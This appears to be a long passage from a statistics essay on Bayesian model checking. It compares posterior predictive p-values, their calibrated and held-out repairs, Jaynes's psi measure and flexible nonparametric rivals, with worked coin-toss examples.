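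partial posterior ∝ prior × p(y | θ) / p(t | θ)

Dividing by p(t | θ) leaves only the information about θ in the rest of the data. The analyst then uses this partial posterior to simulate replicated data as usual. In the example with an assumed mean of zero, this gives exactly the p-value of the ordinary t-test, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Their conditional predictive p-value is similar. It estimates θ from a summary of the data that carries as much information about θ as possible without involving the test quantity. In the same example, that summary is s². Robins and colleagues found that both p-values are calibrated in large samples and have more power than the posterior predictive one.

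The difficulty is that p(t | θ), the probability of the test quantity for every plausible θ, seldom has a formula. For a complicated model, the analyst has to estimate it by simulation. The conditional version is usually even harder to compute, so Bayarri and Berger recommend the partial posterior for routine use.

### Recalibration by double simulation

Hjort and colleagues leave the check alone and find out how its p-value behaves:

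1. Draw parameters from the prior and simulate a data set from them.
2. Fit the model to the simulated data and calculate its posterior predictive p-value.
3. Repeat many times, and find the share of these p-values that are no higher than the real one.

That share is the calibrated p-value. It works for any test quantity or discrepancy, but a thousand simulated data sets require computing a thousand new posteriors and drawing replicated data from each.

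Calibrating the p-value also requires a prior that the analyst is willing to test. Two vague priors can lead to almost the same posterior but very different calibrated p-values, as in Gelman's first example. Hjort and colleagues consider this proper because they see the check as assessing the prior and the rest of the model together. An analyst who chose a vague prior only for convenience could instead follow Robins and colleagues and simulate the data sets from the best-fitting parameters.

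The Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, found that calibrating p-values required a lot of computation. In an earlier analysis, its cosmologists did the calibration with many simulated data sets. To avoid fitting the model to each one from scratch, they reweighted samples from the real data's posterior, a step that *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) calls numerically unstable. The new analysis uses a different measure of agreement, which generally needs no calibration.

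Recalibration changes the scale of the p-values but not their order, so it can't fix a check that doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the model is normal but the data follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers. Neither the ordinary check nor its recalibrated versions could detect the misfit, even with unlimited data, but a check on held-out data detected it with a probability approaching one.

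### Johnson's test and the single random draw

Valen Johnson's *A Bayesian χ² test for goodness-of-fit* describes a way to calibrate a check with hardly any extra computing. The test uses a single random draw of θ from the posterior. For each observation, the analyst calculates the model's probability, given this θ, of a value at or below the one observed. If the model is right, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The analyst sorts them into K equal bins and applies Pearson's chi-squared formula to the counts. In large samples, the result has K − 1 degrees of freedom, however many parameters the model has.

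Nothing has to be subtracted for the fitted parameters. With the three ruler readings, fitting the length lowered the expected chi-squared from 3 to 2. A random draw from the posterior differs from the best fit by about as much as the true length does, so using the draw instead of the best fit brings chi-squared back up to 3 on average.

The disadvantage of using a single posterior draw is that the p-value depends on the draw. For the ruler readings, drawn lengths of 10.10, 10.15 and 10.20 cm give p-values of 0.57, 0.43 and 0.17 with three degrees of freedom. Averaging the p-values over many draws would remove this randomness, but the result would be the posterior predictive p-value again, and the averaging makes p-values bunch near one half.

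Covington and Miller combine the p-values from the draws differently. They convert each one to tan[π(0.5 − p)], average the results and turn the average back into a p-value. Very small p-values dominate this average. If one draw in a hundred gives 0.0001 and the others all give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.01. Their method also expresses every parameter and observation as a number that should be uniform between 0 and 1. An analyst can then test the parameters against their prior, or look for dependence between neighbouring observations.

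### Checking against held-out data

The most direct way to avoid using the data twice is to fit the model to one part and test it on the rest. Moran and colleagues proved that the resulting p-value is calibrated in large samples. They acknowledge that splitting can reduce power because the posterior uses less data, that the p-value depends on how the analyst divides the data, and that some test quantities make sense only for the whole data set.

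Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently proposed a similar method. One version splits the data once. The other divides the data into several parts, splits each part, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. They show that the power of the second version approaches one as the data accumulate. This version requires fitting the model several times, though each fit uses only a fraction of the data.

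Using held-out data instead of a posterior predictive check can make a large practical difference. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) studies Bayesian inference in which the likelihood is raised to a power, called the learning rate, to give the data more or less weight. In one normal model, the check's p-value depended only on the learning rate, not on the data, even when the data came from a distribution with much heavier tails. The check therefore always selected the lowest learning rate available. The resulting 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as the intervals produced when held-out data were used to choose the learning rate.

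*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) extends held-out checks to models that generate synthetic data from hidden variables. Developers often fit such a model with a simple prior for the hidden variables, then generate data using hidden values drawn from a distribution inferred from real examples. Checking this procedure takes three separate portions of data, one to fit the model, one to estimate the distribution of hidden values and one for the test. In 500 simulated trials with portions of 5,000, 5,000 and 1,000 observations, the p-values were close to uniform even when the simple prior was wrong, but few small studies could set aside that much data.

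Hierarchical models, in which each group has its own parameters, allow a compromise that takes less computation. The analyst can simulate new parameters for each group instead of reusing the fitted ones. The resulting p-value is still conservative but usually less so, according to *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025).

### Leaving out one observation at a time

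Leave-one-out checks hold back much less data. For each observation, they use a fit to all the others to calculate the probability of a value no higher than the one observed. They then test whether these probabilities, which are the ones in the plot that Säilynoja and colleagues recommend, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. However, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that the probabilities are not independent, because each observation helps to predict all the others.

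The ruler readings show this dependence. Predicting each reading from the mean of the other two gives errors of −0.15, 0 and 0.15 cm, which add up to zero, as they would for any three readings. The corresponding probabilities are 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89, which are more evenly spread than three independent numbers would usually be. Standard tests of uniformity allow for more unevenness than this, so they reject too few models. The dependence weakens as data accumulate but grows with the effective number of parameters.

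Tesso and Vehtari measured the effect with simulated data from 50 groups, fitting a flexible curve and a separate level for each group. The fitted model was essentially correct, so a calibrated test with a 5% threshold should have rejected it 5% of the time. They simulated 5,000 data sets for each of six combinations of flexibility and sample size:

| Test | Correct models rejected |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, ignoring dependence | 0–0.2% |
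| Anderson–Darling, ignoring dependence | 0–5.6% |
| POT-C | 0.4–6.8% |
| PIET-C | 4.7–5.2% |
| Single posterior draw | 4.4–6.0% |
| Covington and Miller's combined draws | 6.3–10.7% |

Two of Tesso and Vehtari's own tests, POT-C and PIET-C, calculate a p-value for each point and combine these p-values with the tangent formula, which tolerates dependence between them. PIET-C measures how far each observation lies in the tails of its prediction, while POT-C puts the leave-one-out probabilities in order and compares each with its expected position. Covington and Miller had reported error rates close to the target for their method, but in these simulations it rejected up to twice as many correct models as intended.

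No test had the most power against every fault. PIET-C had by far the most power when the real data had heavier tails than the normal model. When the tails were lighter, the power of Tesso and Vehtari's tests fell to zero. This makes sense for PIET-C because such data contain too few extreme values rather than too many. In simulations based on a clinical trial of a treatment for cannabis dependence, noise in the individual observations mattered more than uncertainty about the parameters. Covington and Miller's method had more power than PIET-C in these simulations, as did a single posterior draw in some cases, but POT-C did slightly better than either.

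### The repairs applied to twenty tosses

The coin record is small enough to calculate most of these p-values exactly. Each one is the probability of so few switches, or of an equally extreme result on the adjusted scale:

| Check | p-value |
|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.029 |
| Partial posterior predictive | 0.008 |
| Number of heads fixed at seven | 0.002 |
| Switches minus the number expected from the share of heads | 0.0009 |
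| Recalibrated, with data simulated from the uniform prior | 0.0007 |
| Recalibrated, with data simulated from a fair coin | 0.002 |
| Fitted to the first ten tosses, tested on the last ten | 0.046 |
| Fitted to the last ten tosses, tested on the first ten | 0.41 |

The two held-out results differ ninefold although they use the same split. Because the last ten tosses contain only two heads, a model fitted to them implies a heavily biased coin that rarely switches, so the two switches in the first ten look normal. Splitting is a poor choice for a record this short. Leave-one-out probabilities would not help either, because the prediction for each toss depends only on the number of heads among the other nineteen, not on their order.

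Subtracting the expected number of switches gives nearly the same p-value as recalibration with the uniform prior and doesn't require a second round of simulation. It is the first repair to try when the data set is small and the model is quick to refit.

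## Can a model be rejected when no alternative is named?

An analyst who runs a posterior predictive check, or one of its corrected versions, takes a low p-value as a reason to doubt the model even if nobody has a better one. Many Bayesian statisticians object that data can count against one model only by favouring another, and that a test with no stated alternative therefore either gives no evidence against the model or relies on an unstated one.

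### The case against

The objection has four steps:

1. A low probability for the data is not evidence against a model. A fair coin gives each of the 1,048,576 possible records of twenty tosses the same tiny probability, and one of them has to occur.
2. What matters is whether some other hypothesis gives the data a higher probability.
3. Switching from the whole record to a test quantity doesn't avoid this comparison. The analyst still has to decide which quantity to use and which of its values count as extreme, and this depends on which departures from the model seem plausible.
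4. A test with no stated alternative is therefore a comparison with unstated ones.

The first two steps are aimed at Ronald Fisher's account of significance tests. Fisher treated them as a version of modus tollens, the rule that if A implies B and B is false, then A is false too. After a very improbable result, he wrote, "Either an exceedingly rare chance has occurred, or the theory is not true." The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* points out that the rule changes when probabilities replace certainties. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' theorem gives

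P(h | e) / P(h) = P(e | h) / P(e)

So h loses probability only if e is less probable under h than it is overall. The overall probability is

P(e) = P(e | h) P(h) + P(e | not h) P(not h)

and nobody can calculate it without saying how probable the evidence would be if h were false.

For the third step, suppose an analyst looks at the twenty tosses and then chooses a test quantity, the number of tosses that match this exact record. All twenty match, which would happen with a fair coin about once in a million sets of twenty tosses, so the fair-coin model fails badly. It would have failed just as badly with any other record. If the analyst counts mismatches instead, the p-value is one. In the discussion under the statistician Stephen Senn's blog post *Fisher’s Alternative to the Alternative* (2015), a commenter credits Jerzy Neyman with showing that an analyst with a completely free choice of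 test quantity can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

In his textbook *Principles of Uncertainty*, Joseph Kadane jokes about a test that ignores the data and rejects the model whenever a coin lands tails, which it does 5% of the time. This rejects a true model in 5% of experiments, as a 5% test should. The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes the joke in *Return to the comedy hour on significance tests* (2012) and denies that the rules of testing allow such a procedure, because a test must do more than reject true models rarely. Her answer is fair, but the obvious extra requirement is that the test should reject more often when the model is wrong, and how much more often depends on how the model is wrong.

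### The case for

Defenders of testing without an alternative start from what the model implies:

1. A model has many consequences for what the data should look like, and an analyst can work these out without a rival.
2. The analyst can pick a feature that matters and find that the model almost never reproduces it.
3. This is good evidence of a fault in the model, even if nobody knows the cause.
4. The check doesn't have to give the probability that the model is true. It only has to show whether the model needs work, and preferably where.

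Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give two examples from physics. By the early twentieth century, several problems, including Mercury's orbit, had made it clear that Newtonian physics needed to change, before relativity and quantum mechanics were available to replace it. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be exactly right, because they are incompatible, although no accepted theory replaces them.

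Gelman and Shalizi also give an example from social network research. Some fitted models matched the average features of the real network, but only by mixing two types of simulated network that both looked very different from it. Researchers could see that these models were wrong before they had developed better ones.

Fisher had an answer to the charge of hidden alternatives. Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed a theory for choosing the test with the greatest power against a particular alternative. In a 1938 letter to the biologist Chester Bliss, Fisher objected that their method depends on "hidden postulates", which only long experience could justify. Senn takes these postulates to be the alternative hypotheses. An analyst who knew which alternative would hold whenever the model failed would already know more than the experiment was meant to find out. On this view, scientists learn from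 experience which test quantities tend to reveal a model's faults, and that knowledge is more basic than any list of alternatives.

Senn has a lot of sympathy for this argument but thinks it isn't entirely fair to Neyman and Pearson, because few statisticians have enough experience to rely on it alone. When combining the results of medical trials, for example, Senn prefers to compare treatments by odds ratios rather than differences in risk. This preference began with theory, and later studies of many trials supported it.

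Fisher's argument shows that a test doesn't need a fully specified rival. An analyst who counts switches in a record of coin tosses has in mind coins that tend to repeat their last result, but doesn't have to say how strong that tendency is. The expected direction of the misfit is enough to compute a p-value, but a Bayes factor requires the probability of the data under the rival, which the direction alone doesn't give. So the objection is right that a test quantity is more sensitive to some alternatives than to others, but this doesn't make the test a disguised Bayesian comparison.

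### Jaynes's question: how much could the best rival gain?

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that an analyst define a class of rival models, without proposing any particular one, and calculate how much the best of them could improve the fit.

The analyst has to limit the class of hypotheses, because otherwise the best-fitting one is always a sure-thing hypothesis, which gives the observed data probability one. For any record of twenty tosses, that hypothesis makes the data 1,048,576 times as probable as the fair coin does. Schiffels (2017), in *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives*, a blog post about Jaynes's method, sets its prior probability to zero. A milder answer is to split the prior probability equally among the sure-thing hypotheses, one for each possible record, since there is no reason to prefer any of them before the tosses.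 Each then gets about a millionth of the group's prior probability, which cancels its advantage in fitting the data.

Jaynes used what he called the Bernoulli class, in which trials are independent and each outcome has the same probability every time. If outcome i occurs nᵢ times in N trials, the member of the class that fits best gives each outcome a probability equal to its observed frequency, nᵢ/N. For a model with probabilities pᵢ, Jaynes's psi measure compares the two:

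ψ = 10 Σ nᵢ log₁₀[nᵢ / (N pᵢ)]

ψ is measured in decibels, so a ψ of 10 means that the best rival makes the data 10 times as probable as the model does, and a ψ of 20 means 100 times. A prior over the class averages the rivals' likelihoods, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it, so ψ also limits the Bayes factor that any such prior could produce against the model. Searching the class for a better model would gain little if ψ is small. A large ψ means that some rival fits much better, but that rival may not be plausible.

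Schiffels works through an example with 55 heads in 100 tosses. The best-fitting biased coin makes this result 1.65 times as probable as a fair coin does, a ψ of 2.2 decibels. If the two coins have equal prior probabilities, the fair coin's posterior probability is 0.38, which Schiffels notes is close to the two-sided p-value of 0.37. The agreement is a coincidence, since the posterior probability and p-value are 0.12 and 0.057 with 60 heads, and 0.5 and 1 with 50 heads. Because the biased coin is chosen to fit the data as well as possible, the fair coin's posterior probability can never exceed one half, and 0.38 is best read as the lowest value that any biased coin could produce from equal priors.

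### The three-outcome coin

Jaynes compared ψ with chi-squared using a thick coin that can land on its edge. In 29 tosses, it lands heads 14 times, tails 14 times and on its edge once. One model, based on experience with coins, assigns probabilities of 0.499 to heads, 0.499 to tails and 0.002 to an edge. The other assigns one third to each outcome, as someone who had never seen a coin might.

For the sensible model, the expected counts are 14.471 heads, 14.471 tails and 0.058 edges, so

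ψ = 10 × [28 log₁₀(14/14.471) + log₁₀(1/0.058)] = 10 × (−0.402 + 1.237) = 8.3

With equal thirds, all three expected counts are 9.667, and

ψ = 10 × [28 log₁₀(14/9.667) + log₁₀(1/9.667)] = 10 × (4.504 − 0.985) = 35.2

The difference of 26.9 decibels means that the sensible model makes the data about 480 times as probable. Yet chi-squared is lower for equal thirds:

| Model | Chi-squared | p-value from the chi-squared distribution | Exact p-value | Probability of the counts | ψ (decibels) |
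|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 15.33 | 0.0005 | 0.056 | 0.0082 | 8.3 |
| Equal thirds | 11.66 | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.000017 | 35.2 |
| Best-fitting frequencies | 0 | – | – | 0.056 | 0 |

Schiffels gives 0.027 as the probability of the counts under the best-fitting frequencies, but the correct figure is 0.056:

29! / (14! 14! 1!) × (14/29)²⁸ × (1/29) ≈ 0.056

With equal priors, the sensible model's posterior probability against the best rival is therefore 0.13 instead of Schiffels's 0.23, and the figure for equal thirds is 0.0003 instead of 0.00063. The correction doesn't change which model looks better.

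The one toss that landed on edge contributes 15.30 of the sensible model's chi-squared of 15.33, because the formula divides by the expected count of 0.058. But an edge isn't that surprising, since the sensible model would produce at least one edge in 5.6% of sets of 29 tosses.

The blog post *Why pseudoscientists like the chi-square test (and why it shouldn't be taught)* (2010) uses this example to argue for removing chi-squared from textbooks. The exact p-values in the table don't support going that far. They come from adding up the probabilities of all sets of counts with a chi-squared at least as high as the observed one, and they rank the two models sensibly. The error is using the standard chi-squared distribution when an expected count is far below one, which textbooks usually warn against.

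Jaynes's own position is more moderate. In a section called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, he writes that chi-squared can mislead when the model fits very poorly, but that it amounts to the same thing as his measure, ψ, within one or two standard deviations of the best fit. For the fair coin and the twenty tosses, ψ is 3.97 decibels. Dividing by 2.17 to convert to the scale of chi-squared gives 1.83, close to the 1.8 from Pearson's formula.

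Another objection in the same blog post is that chi-squared depends on how the analyst groups the data. Suppose the coin has six faces, with two equally likely faces for each original outcome, and the counts are 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 and 1. The sensible model's chi-squared rises from 15.3 to 32.6, while the equal-thirds model's barely changes. ψ rises by 3.0 decibels for both models, so the difference between their ψ values stays the same.

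This is an advantage when comparing two models, but ψ for a single model still depends on the grouping, because with more categories the best rival can fit more details of the data. Like chi-squared, ψ has to be compared with a benchmark. With large counts, ψ for a true model averages about 2.2 decibels per free parameter in the class.

### Changing the class for the twenty tosses

The choice of class matters even more when order is important. The next table shows how much the best member of each class improves on a fair coin for the twenty tosses:

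| Class of rivals | Factor gained | ψ (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses with one unknown bias | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Each toss has the same chance of differing from the one before | 132 | 21.2 |
| As above, with separate chances after heads and after tails | 255 | 24.1 |
| Independent tosses, each with its own bias | 1,048,576 | 60.2 |

In the second class, the best-fitting chance of a switch is 3/19, the observed share. If the first toss has an even chance of heads, the record has a probability of ½ × (3/19)³ × (16/19)¹⁶, which is 132 times its probability under a fair coin.

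Someone who considered only biased coins would conclude that looking further could gain them almost nothing, while someone who allowed for switching would conclude that it could gain them a lot. The last class includes the sure-thing hypothesis, because the best choice is to give each toss a bias of 0 or 1 to match its outcome.

A factor of 132 doesn't show that the coin tends to repeat itself. If an analyst initially put the odds against this tendency at 1,000 to 1, the odds would still favor a fair coin by at least 7.6 to 1. Averaging over every possible chance of switching, instead of taking the best-fitting one, would make the factor smaller.

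Jaynes's method is most useful when an analyst has good reason to believe that a certain class contains every realistic rival. The method then shows whether a rival is worth looking for. It can't show that the class is too narrow.

### Checking outside Bayesian updating

Gelman and Shalizi think that analysts need something other than Bayesian updating to discover that their class of models is too narrow. They compare the scientist to an employer and the Bayesian calculation to an employee who can't be trusted without supervision. The calculation assumes that the list of models is complete, but the scientist doesn't believe this and so has to check the results.

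More data don't correct a wrong list. Under fairly general conditions, after n observations the posterior distribution behaves approximately like

p(θ | y) ≈ p(θ) exp{−n [d(θ) − d*]}

where d(θ) measures how far the model with parameter θ falls short of the true distribution, per observation, and d* is the smallest shortfall on the list. The posterior depends only on the difference between d(θ) and d*, so it doesn't show whether d* itself is large.

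For example, suppose that the chance of a switch really is 3/19. Heads and tails then occur equally often in the long run, so an analyst who assumes independent tosses will become more and more certain that θ is 0.5, which is the correct share of heads. The posterior for θ will not show that each new toss favours the true model by a factor of about 1.29 on average, which grows to more than 100 billion over 100 tosses.

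The statistician Mark Schervish wrote that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He argued that if a list contains every distribution an analyst is willing to consider, rejecting the whole list means giving up on probability models. If the analyst is willing to consider others, they belong on the list. Gelman and Shalizi replied that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct, and that such a list would be impossible to work with. They also thought that adding an entry for "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because it can greatly change the other probabilities. Schervish's advice to enlarge the list is reasonable, but the analyst first needs a way to notice that the list is too short.

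In one of Gelman and Shalizi's examples, researchers studied how redrawing electoral districts affected partisan bias in US state legislatures. The usual model assumes that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount, so a graph of bias afterwards against bias beforehand should show parallel lines for states with and without redistricting. Instead, the line was much steeper for states without it. A new model with separate slopes led the researchers to conclude that the main effect of redistricting was to bring bias closer to zero, not to favour either party.

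In another example, Gelman and colleagues modelled how income affected voting. They first assumed that income had the same effect in every state, but graphs showed that this was wrong. They then let the effect vary by state and found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. This model also failed when they extended the work to the 2008 election and to different ethnic groups, so they had to expand it again.

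Gelman and Shalizi say that they rejected the redistricting model without specifying any alternative, which is true in the sense that they had not yet fitted one. But their choice of graph, like the choice of a test quantity, made some alternatives easier to detect than others. A graph with a separate line for each group shows unequal slopes well but would be much worse at showing, say, a trend over time. The graph had the advantage of also showing them what to change.

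*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this approach "falsificationist Bayesianism", after Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their theories. It is also close to Mayo's philosophy, in which passing a test supports a model if the test would probably have exposed an error had there been one. Gelman similarly writes in *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics ...* (2024) that ridiculous answers from a Bayesian model are useful because they alert the analyst to a problem that might otherwise go unnoticed.

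### Kruschke's reply: expand the model

Kruschke agrees that analysts should check their models, but not that they should reject one on the basis of a p-value with no alternative. To show why, he simulated 50 data points from a curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line with normal errors. The plot showed an upward curve. Kruschke measured it by adding the residuals of the first and last points and subtracting those of the two middle ones:

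T = r₁ + r₅₀ − r₂₅ − r₂₆

The posterior predictive p-value was 0.116, so the check did not reject the straight line. The next model added a squared term and allowed for outliers. Its 95% interval for the squared term's coefficient was 0.20 to 0.26, far from zero.

Kruschke next looked for a fault in this second model, which had the same form as the one that generated the data. The residuals seemed to twist slightly around the middle of the plot. He defined a test quantity to measure this "torsion", using only the points that made it look strongest, and got a p-value of 0.032, so the check rejected the correct model at the usual 5% level.

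Kruschke concludes that the result of a p-value test is either a foregone conclusion, because the model is almost certainly false, or ambiguous, because another test quantity might give a different answer. He recommends adding the suspected feature to the model and estimating its size. A strange feature such as torsion would then need enough evidence to outweigh a sceptical prior, whereas checking for it with a test quantity has no such requirement.

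The torsion example is a good warning against choosing a test quantity after looking at the data. The curvature example is less convincing, because T uses only 4 of the 50 points and the outliers had inflated the straight-line model's estimate of the noise. A quantity based on all the points might well have detected the curve.

Kruschke's remedy works well for the coin. If each toss has an unknown chance of differing from the one before, with a uniform prior, then three switches in nineteen pairs give a posterior mean of 4/21, or 19%, for that chance. The posterior probability that it is a half or more is 0.0013. This analysis is more informative than the p-value of 0.0022 for a fair coin because it also estimates how strongly the tosses cluster. But the analyst has to suspect clustering before adding it to the model, and that suspicion comes from looking at the runs or counting the switches.

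Kruschke suggests that even this step might be Bayesian. Some cognitive scientists describe perception as inference from a large mental library of possible patterns, each with a prior probability. On that theory, someone who sees a curve in a plot has already compared the straight line with an alternative. Kruschke doesn't claim that the theory is true, and his practical advice doesn't depend on it. If true, the theory would help explain why people find some alternatives without trying and never think of others.

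In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) also accept much of the criticism. They agree that a distribution over a fixed set of models shouldn't be the only tool of inference, but they want to keep Bayesian confirmation theory, which measures support for hypotheses by changes in their probability. Their humble Bayesian treats the results as conditional on the models considered and checks whether those models are good enough to support conclusions about the real world.

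This position overlaps with Gelman and Shalizi's, since both sides want analysts to check models and revise them. They disagree about whether posterior probabilities of models are worth calculating when the list of models is known to be incomplete. Gelman and Shalizi generally avoid them, partly because details of the prior that hardly affect the estimates within each model can greatly affect the comparison between models. When two models seem plausible, they prefer to build a larger one that includes both.

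### Data that did not occur

Another objection comes from the likelihood principle. A commenter on Senn's post quotes the statistician A. W. F. Edwards's version, in which the likelihood function contains all the evidence about a parameter "within a statistical model". P-values violate this principle because they also depend on results the experiment could have produced but did not. Harold Jeffreys complained in 1939 that such a test can reject a true hypothesis for failing to predict results that never occurred.

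In the twenty-toss example, the posterior predictive p-value for three switches was 0.029 if the experimenter had planned twenty tosses and 0.071 if the plan was to stop at the thirteenth tail. The factor of 132 in favour of the best switching model is the same under both plans, because it depends only on the probability of the record that occurred. Jaynes's measure therefore satisfies the likelihood principle, but an analyst who wants to know how often a fair coin would produce such a high ψ still needs to know the plan.

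The best reply is that the likelihood principle applies only "within a statistical model." It covers estimating the parameters of a model the analyst already accepts, not deciding whether to accept the model. For the coin, an analyst who used only the likelihood under independent tosses would have to ignore the runs. Once a switching model is proposed, its likelihood takes the runs into account, and the objection to p-values becomes much stronger because the analyst can compare the two models directly instead.

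### What a check is for

In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman distinguishes model checking from hypothesis testing by the analyst's attitude. In a hypothesis test, researchers usually want to reject the hypothesis, because rejecting it supports something they find more interesting. In a model check, they like the model, already know it is false, and want to find where it fails so they can improve it. Gelman therefore has no interest in a test designed to reject true models exactly 5% of the time and false ones as often as possible.

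Greenland asks how Gelman would then tell a good check from a bad one, since a check with little power to detect serious faults is of little use. Greenland also wants p-values to be calibrated, so that readers can interpret them in the usual way. Gelman answers that the right check depends on how the analyst will use the model. For example, a test for lopsided data can miss an excess of extreme values. They end by agreeing that they both want to understand how models fail, though Greenland remarks that they "diverge about devilish details".

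Greenland's question deserves a fuller answer than Gelman gives. An analyst who checks a model for a particular purpose should be able to name a fault that would matter for that purpose and estimate how often the check would find it. The analyst doesn't have to believe the fault exists or give it a probability. For the twenty tosses, someone worried about clustering might decide in advance to reject the fair-coin model if there were five switches or fewer. This rule would reject the model 3.2% of the time if the coin were fair, and 93% of the time if each toss after the first had a 3/19 chance of differing from the one before.

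## Can one flexible model stand in for everything else?

Kruschke recommends adding a suspected feature to the model, but an analyst with no particular suspicion needs another method. One option is to compare the model with a rival flexible enough to imitate almost any realistic alternative. This gives an ordinary Bayes factor, in which the flexible model stands in for the unspecified alternative. Unlike Jaynes's ψ, this Bayes factor depends on how the prior spreads probability over the class of rivals.

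### Distributions that can bend

Suppose the question is whether independent measurements follow a normal distribution. For each measurement x, let u be the tested model's probability of a value at or below x, which, as in Johnson's test, is uniform if the model is true. Robert and Rousseau therefore treat the alternative as a general distribution for u. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1998), in *Bayesian goodness-of-fit testing using infinite-dimensional exponential families*, had built such a rival by multiplying the tested density f₀ by a correction:

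f(x) = f₀(x) exp[ψ₁φ₁(u) + ψ₂φ₂(u) + … − c]

The φ's are fixed curves of increasing complexity, and c makes the total probability equal one. The first curve might move probability from low values to high ones, and the second might move it from the middle to both tails. The coefficients ψ have normal priors centred on zero. When they are all zero, the rival is identical to the tested model. Verdinelli and Wasserman proved that their Bayes factor favours the correct hypothesis as data accumulate. The proof holds only for certain priors and leaves one setting free, for which they suggest a default based on simulations.

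Berger and Guglielmi (2001), in *Bayesian and conditional frequentist testing of a parametric model versus nonparametric alternatives*, used a Polya tree instead. The tree splits the range of possible values at the tested model's median, then keeps splitting each piece into two parts that are equally probable under the tested model. In the rival model, each part's share of the probability is random, with a Beta(a, a) prior centred on one half, and a large a keeps the rival close to the tested model.

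Each split works like a test of whether a coin is fair. If eight of ten measurements lie above the median, the first split favours the rival by a factor of 2¹⁰ / (11 × 45), or 2.1, when a = 1. When a = 100, the factor is only 1.06, because the rival then hardly differs from the tested model. If the measurements divide evenly, the split favours the tested model by a factor of 2.7 when a = 1.

The tested model usually has unknown parameters too, such as a mean and a standard deviation, often with vague priors that don't total one. The Bayes factor could then contain an arbitrary constant. Berger and Guglielmi avoid this by requiring both models to make the same predictions for the smallest sample that can determine the parameters, which is two measurements for a normal distribution. The Bayes factor for two measurements is then exactly one, which makes sense because they contain no information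 about the distribution's shape.

### Curves of misfit

For a model that predicts a curve, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to add the misfit as a second, unknown curve:

measurement = model prediction + δ(x) + measurement error

They gave δ a Gaussian-process prior, a probability distribution over curves. A curve's values at any set of points are jointly normal, and values at neighbouring points are usually similar. The analyst chooses τ, the typical size of the misfit, and the distance over which the misfit changes.

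Take ten residuals that are all exactly +1, from a model with no fitted parameters. Chi-squared is 10 for ten degrees of freedom, which the rule counts as a perfect fit. If δ changes so slowly that it is practically constant over the ten points, the Bayes factor in favour of a misfit is

exp[τ²S² / (2 + 2nτ²)] / √(1 + nτ²)

where n is the number of points and S the sum of the residuals, both 10 here. With τ = 1, in units of the measurement error, the factor is 28. If the residuals alternate between +1 and −1 instead, chi-squared is the same but S is zero, and the factor is 0.30, which favours the original model.

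The factor also depends heavily on τ. For the ten positive residuals, it is 1.5 with τ = 0.1, 4.7 with τ = 10 and 0.47 with τ = 100. An analyst who expects a very large misfit will find evidence against any misfit at all, because the prior puts most of its probability on misfits much larger than the one in the data.

### Pressure vessels and skulls

*Bayesian test of normality versus a Dirichlet process mixture alternative* (Tokdar and Martin, 2011) tests normality against a mixture of many normal curves. The mixture's shape depends on a setting, α. At low values it is nearly a single normal curve, at intermediate values its overall shape can change, and at high values it is bell-shaped with sharp local spikes. Following Berger and Guglielmi, the paper computes the Bayes factor for a range of settings.

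Berger and Guglielmi applied their Polya tree to the log lifetimes of 100 Kevlar pressure vessels. On the same data, the Bayes factor favoured Tokdar and Martin's mixture over the normal model by about 100,000 to 1 at the mixture's most favourable setting. Berger and Guglielmi's Bayes factor was of similar size.

The second example is less clear. It uses four measurements of each of 150 ancient Egyptian skulls, with the average for each of five periods subtracted. Two standard tests gave p-values of about 0.5. The mixture beat the normal model by about 450,000 to 1 at its best setting, but lost by a large factor over a wide range of others. An analyst who chose one setting beforehand could have reached either conclusion, depending on the setting.

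Putting a prior over the settings averages the mixture's evidence, and the best settings dominate that average. If settings that favourable had just 1% of the prior probability, the evidence would still favour the mixture by about 4,500 to 1. Tokdar and Martin write that averaging over the settings would often favour the normal model, but that is true of a plain average of the normal model's Bayes factors.

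The misfit seems to come from repeated values. The fourth measurement takes only 65 distinct values among the 150 skulls, possibly because of rounding, and the fitted mixture had spikes at the repeated ones. The normal model is therefore false in a way that would hardly matter to someone estimating average skull size.

Berger and Guglielmi treat the best setting much like Jaynes's ψ. They see no reason to doubt the model if even that setting favours the rival only slightly, but they don't reject the model just because that setting favours the rival strongly.

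A flexible rival model won't necessarily detect faults well. Tokdar and Martin simulated samples of 100 observations from three non-normal distributions. Their mixture model detected the misfit most often, but the classical Anderson–Darling test, which needs no rival model, generally did better than the Polya tree, another flexible model.

### Twenty tosses against a switching model

For the twenty tosses, the rival can be the switching model used earlier to illustrate Kruschke's remedy, with a uniform prior for the switching rate r. If the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, the model's evidence is

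½ ∫ r³(1 − r)¹⁶ dr = ½ × 3! × 16! / 20! = 1/38,760

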